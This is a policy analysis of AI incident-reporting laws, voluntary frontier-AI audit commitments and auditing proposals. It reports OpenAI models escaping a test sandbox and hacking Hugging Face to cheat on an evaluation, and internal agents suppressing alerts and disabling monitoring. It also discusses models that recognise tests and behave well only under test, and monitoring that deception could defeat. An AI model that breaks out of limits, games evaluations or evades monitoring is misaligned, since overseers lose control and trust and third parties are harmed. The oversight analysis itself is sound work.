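Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

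There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors could help someone repeat the evasion. But outsiders cannot tell a company that had no incidents from one that hid them, much as job applicants in New York cannot tell what a missing bias audit means. The state may not know either, unless an employee speaks up.

SB 53 protects employees who report violations or catastrophic dangers, but only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports that colleagues skipped a promised test, but she may have no protection if she reports a danger that breaks no rule. This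 distinction matters because her employer wrote the framework that determines much of what counts as a breach.

Employees who do qualify get fairly strong protection. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If a covered employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

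An incident may also happen where the developer cannot see it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's memo approving the New York law, which lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unrelated company has modified its model. That is fair to the developer, but the law firm's account mentions no duty on the other company to supply the missing facts.

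### A break-in below the reporting threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Two models were involved, and they were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

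California's law for exactly this kind of company did not require a report. The state said the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, explains. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
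2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The act defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count during a test designed to provoke such deception.

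A break-in at another company's servers is unlikely to meet the first three unless people are hurt or the losses are enormous. The fourth requires no injury, but it depends on whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the developer is the first to judge that.

Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that EU rules required OpenAI to report the same event, but warn that similar incidents in future may not qualify. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. But according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if the blog post appeared before OpenAI told the AI Office.

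In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. One critic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could hold back smaller competitors. OpenAI may want the requirement partly for that reason, but it would also help inspectors, because monitoring produces logs and a duty to report incidents is of little use if developers don't monitor for them.

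### The first inquiries

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the break-in, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

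Boone describes claims of public nuisance and deception and does not mention SB 53. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices, which could cost the company far more than $1 million. OpenAI says Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

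The deception claim somewhat supports the argument for public commitments, because Bonta can compare what OpenAI promised with what its models did. The suit also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to the fourth kind of incident in SB 53 than the break-in does. If OpenAI filed a report about it, the public has no right to see the report.

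The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order safeguards, fine companies and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three weeks later, the office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It can fine a company just for giving false answers. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

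The European Commission prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if these fail. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, found the office very cooperative before August. Dialogue may well fix problems faster than fines would, and a company is more likely to admit a weakness in private. But outsiders can't tell whether the office found a breach, accepted a poor excuse or had good reason to be satisfied.

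As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 or under the EU's rules for these models appears to be public. New York's law has not yet taken effect. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised totals. Readers of those reports will not learn which companies reported incidents or whether other companies should have.

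## Outside auditors for frontier developers

Only someone with access to a developer can check whether its staff follow its public safety framework, and California's law gives no official that access. In autumn 2026 six companies agreed to admit outside auditors but did not settle how much the auditors would see.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the signatories agreed to work to prevent such break-ins and to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended.

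The accord combines internal controls, company monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) calls it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized the terms as "police yourselves".

The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists it:

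| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

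The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of these commitments requires a company to publish what they find.

### Hiring the auditor before setting the standards

Each company must choose its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. It will probably agree the fee, scope and access at the same time. If the standards cover something outside the contract, the auditor may have no right to examine it. The company might also ask the auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own advice.

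The standards can also differ between companies. One company might require a person to approve every connection between an AI agent and an outside network, while another requires only a weekly review of alerts. If an agent at the second company broke into someone's servers on a Monday and staff noticed on Friday, the company would still have met its standard. The accord's broader test has a similar weakness, because a system can work exactly as designed even if the design provides too little protection.

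Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. Even New York's limited rule on audits of hiring tools disqualifies anyone who helped develop the tool.

Hiring the auditor first has some merit, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works and could warn it that a draft standard is too vague to test. This order does little harm if the contract lets the auditor widen the scope later. But a board committee that meets by 31 January may have had an auditor for only a month, so it will probably have little to review beyond the company's own account.

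### City bills and federal reviews

The New York City Council is considering making outside validation of AI systems compulsory. On 25 September its speaker, Julie Menin, who once ran the city department that enforces the hiring law, announced a package of AI bills. Under the bills, companies could sell an AI system in the city only if it had a kill switch and an outside body had validated it. The bills would also pay whistleblowers and let New Yorkers sue AI companies over harm from "jailbroken" tools, whose safeguards a user has defeated, according to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026). Council members questioned company representatives at a hearing on 5 October. *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (McDonough, 2026) suggests the members were not impressed.

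Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but a condition on sales would apparently apply to the companies that build the systems. It would not cover models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when there may not yet have been anything to validate for sale.

Federal agencies can already examine some models before release. An executive order that Trump signed in June asks developers for about a month of early access, down from 90 days in a draft (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the government cannot approve or block a release (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI's *Coalition Letter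 re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders cannot tell which tests a reviewed model has passed.

The Senate has a bipartisan AI safety bill. According to Gioino, its sponsors include Ted Cruz, who in 2025 proposed banning state AI laws for ten years.

### What an auditor would have to examine

Before any of these promises were made, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) set out in detail what such an audit could involve. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

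Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead people about the developer. Their proposal implies roughly the following access:

| Subject | What the auditor needs | What the auditor could otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Security records, staff interviews and tests of the systems that store model weights | A well-protected public product, but weights that a thief could copy |
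| Internal procedures | Release checklists, decision records, incident reports and interviews across departments | A good policy that staff ignore |
| Test results | The original logs, and the means to rerun a sample of tests | Results that the company picked because they looked good |
| The model itself | Several versions, including one without safeguards, and for deeper checks the weights and internal activity | A dangerous ability that the safeguards usually hide |
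| Models used only internally | A list of all models, records of computing use and logs of what staff used the models for | A riskier model than the one on sale |

Internal models are the hardest to check, because an auditor cannot ask for a model without knowing that it exists. Computing records can reveal one. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, and its records account for 85% of their working time over 90 days. The other 15% is equivalent to 30,000 chips running for the whole period. At the chip speed used in the earlier estimate of training compute, they could perform 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly enough to reach California's threshold for a frontier model. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as broken chips, but the auditor would know to ask about it.

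Outside auditing depends on complete and honest records. Brundage and colleagues concede that tracking computing use well is technically difficult, and that auditors doing less thorough work will have to trust the company's figures.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks sending questions to a model and one who spends three years inside the company could both report finding no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to help readers tell such reports apart. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

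| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, reruns of company tests, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
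| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1 an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 the auditor could add that the company had followed its own release procedure, after checking the records and asking the staff involved. The auditor does not seriously try to find out whether the company is lying until levels 3 and 4.

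Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Only level 1 was achievable when they wrote. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, if investment came quickly.

The six companies have not promised any particular level of audit, so a company could meet its commitment by hiring a level 1 auditor for a single product. Cost is a weak excuse for stopping there, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which California treats a developer as large.

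### What outside evaluators have been able to do

A review by Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that any customer has. Developers that gave more access usually required confidential contracts, and could influence when the evaluators worked, what they examined and what they published. Some developers mentioned outside testing in their reports without naming the testers. They also often updated a system after it was tested without inviting the testers back.

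Government institutes did better. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In some cases the testers also saw internal documents and a model's written reasoning. Among independent groups, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, and Brundage and colleagues count that review as one of the first level 1 audits.

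Testing shortly before release may still come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic pledged to allow this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

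In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

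OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks it does not fulfil Altman's pledge, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the access much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Apollo, for instance, will see selected models, training data and records. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

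Apollo has a stronger right to publish. It plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not ask it to remove a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect what readers can judge.

The terms are stricter for what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but also lets it keep a true and embarrassing remark out of the report if Apollo can't establish it independently. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. New York's hiring auditors have no such arrangement when a client withholds its results.

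### How this compares with earlier audits

The accord avoids some of the problems of New York's hiring audits and repeats others:

| | Hiring audits in New York | Audits under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any employer whose software meets a definition that it applies itself | Six named companies that volunteered |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or the vendor | The developer |
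| Who has the evidence | The vendor and the employer each have part | Mostly the developer |
| What the auditor applies | A set calculation with no pass mark | The company's own standards, once it has them |
| What the company must publish | A summary of the ratios | Nothing under the December timetable |
| Who can punish a breach | A city department, with small fines | Nobody under the accord itself |

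With only six companies, journalists can ask each one in January who its auditor is. If one refuses, they will know which company to pursue, as they could not with New York's employers. The evaluators are also specialists who can design new tests, whereas a hiring auditor mostly follows the city's formula.

A small market makes auditors more dependent on their clients. An auditor with three equally large clients, all frontier developers, would lose a third of its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, as a warning about auditors that rely on a few large clients. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer's goodwill to get access. Personal and commercial ties can matter too. According to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire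 turned it down.

For level 3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a public body to supervise auditors and withdraw their accreditation. These measures would help, but independence isn't enough if auditors have no clear standard to apply, as the European platform audits showed. Auditors of frontier developers will lack a clear standard for nearly everything they examine.

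Published summaries may also hide weak evidence, as New York's tables of ratios often did. Developers have better reasons for secrecy than employers, since a full report might help someone steal or misuse a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and sometimes a regulator, and publishing a version that states the scope, the level of assurance and the auditor's reasoning. They want the auditor to count it against a company if it refuses access without good reason. In the European audits, by contrast, some auditors gave no opinion on the most important duties.

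### Models that change or recognise a test

A frontier developer can change what a model does without retraining it, so a yearly audit, like New York's for hiring software, could go out of date within days. If an auditor finishes on 1 March and the company lets the model send emails on 10 March, the auditor has not tested the system people now use. Even a looser filter or a new instruction to the model can alter the risk.

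Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. An auditor might examine the company's management once or twice a year, test models at each release or serious incident, and use software to watch for smaller changes. The auditor would also compare patterns in a model's answers with those of the audited version to check that customers are getting the same model.

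A harder problem is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Joint work by Apollo and OpenAI has shown that this awareness affects how models behave. A frontier model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, whereas researchers studying explanations of automated decisions had to design models to deceive the testing software.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of a certain kind of task, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. An auditor will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests. In 500 tests, the auditor should expect one case instead of ten, and has about a 37% chance of seeing none (0.998⁵⁰⁰). More tests of the same kind would eventually reveal some misbehaviour, but the auditor would still underestimate the rate by a factor of ten.

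Records of a model's real work are valuable to auditors because the model had less reason to suspect a test. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion by OpenAI's models when the company uses them internally, and METR will sample what models did in training. An auditor with access to a model's internal activity can also look for signs that the model has recognised a test, though this takes deeper access than most evaluators have had.

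The worst harms may be too rare to appear in any records. If a model fails in a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If the model handles 100 million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 30,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once in a billion tasks, the auditor would need about 3 billion tests that resembled real use, all without a failure.

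A hiring tool that disadvantages women does so across thousands of ordinary applications, so an auditor can usually measure the harm directly. Auditors of frontier models have to look for the conditions that would make a disaster possible. They can test a model with its safeguards removed, try to defeat the company's monitoring, or study near misses, as aviation investigators do. These methods can reveal a serious weakness, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how likely it is to harm someone.

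### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers have reasonable objections to giving outsiders this much access. Their training methods are commercially valuable, and qualified evaluators are so few that competitors will probably have to share some of them. Companies preparing for a merger often handle the same problem with "clean teams", people who may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI auditors, along with monitored computers and work on the developer's premises. Some risk remains, because an evaluator can't forget a useful training method after seeing it.

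Security is a stronger objection. Thieves have already taken research from at least two frontier companies, and every extra person with access gives them another target. Export controls may also prevent foreign evaluators from seeing some material. But an auditor can often test a model without receiving a copy of it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps the auditor from taking the model and the company from seeing the tests. So far they have used it only on small models not in commercial use. Nobody has yet shown that such protection works for the full access that levels 3 and 4 require.

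Developers also fear delay. Altman told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before releasing AI would be a disaster, according to Gioino. Trump put off signing the order with the 90-day review after industry pushback, according to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. If a company released a model every two months and each needed a three-month audit first, the auditors would soon fall behind.

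Most of an audit can be done well before a release, though. Security and internal procedures change slowly, so auditors can examine them in advance, and evaluators who already work inside the company can start on a model while it is still in training. The auditors under the accord can't stop a release anyway, but a company could give their findings more influence by publishing in advance which ones would lead it to delay a release.

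Voluntary audits also put cooperative companies at a disadvantage, because they spend money and staff time that competitors can save. Microsoft and Amazon have safety policies for frontier AI but are not among the six signatories. A law requiring the same audit of every frontier developer would remove that disadvantage, though it would also need to keep the audit affordable for smaller developers.
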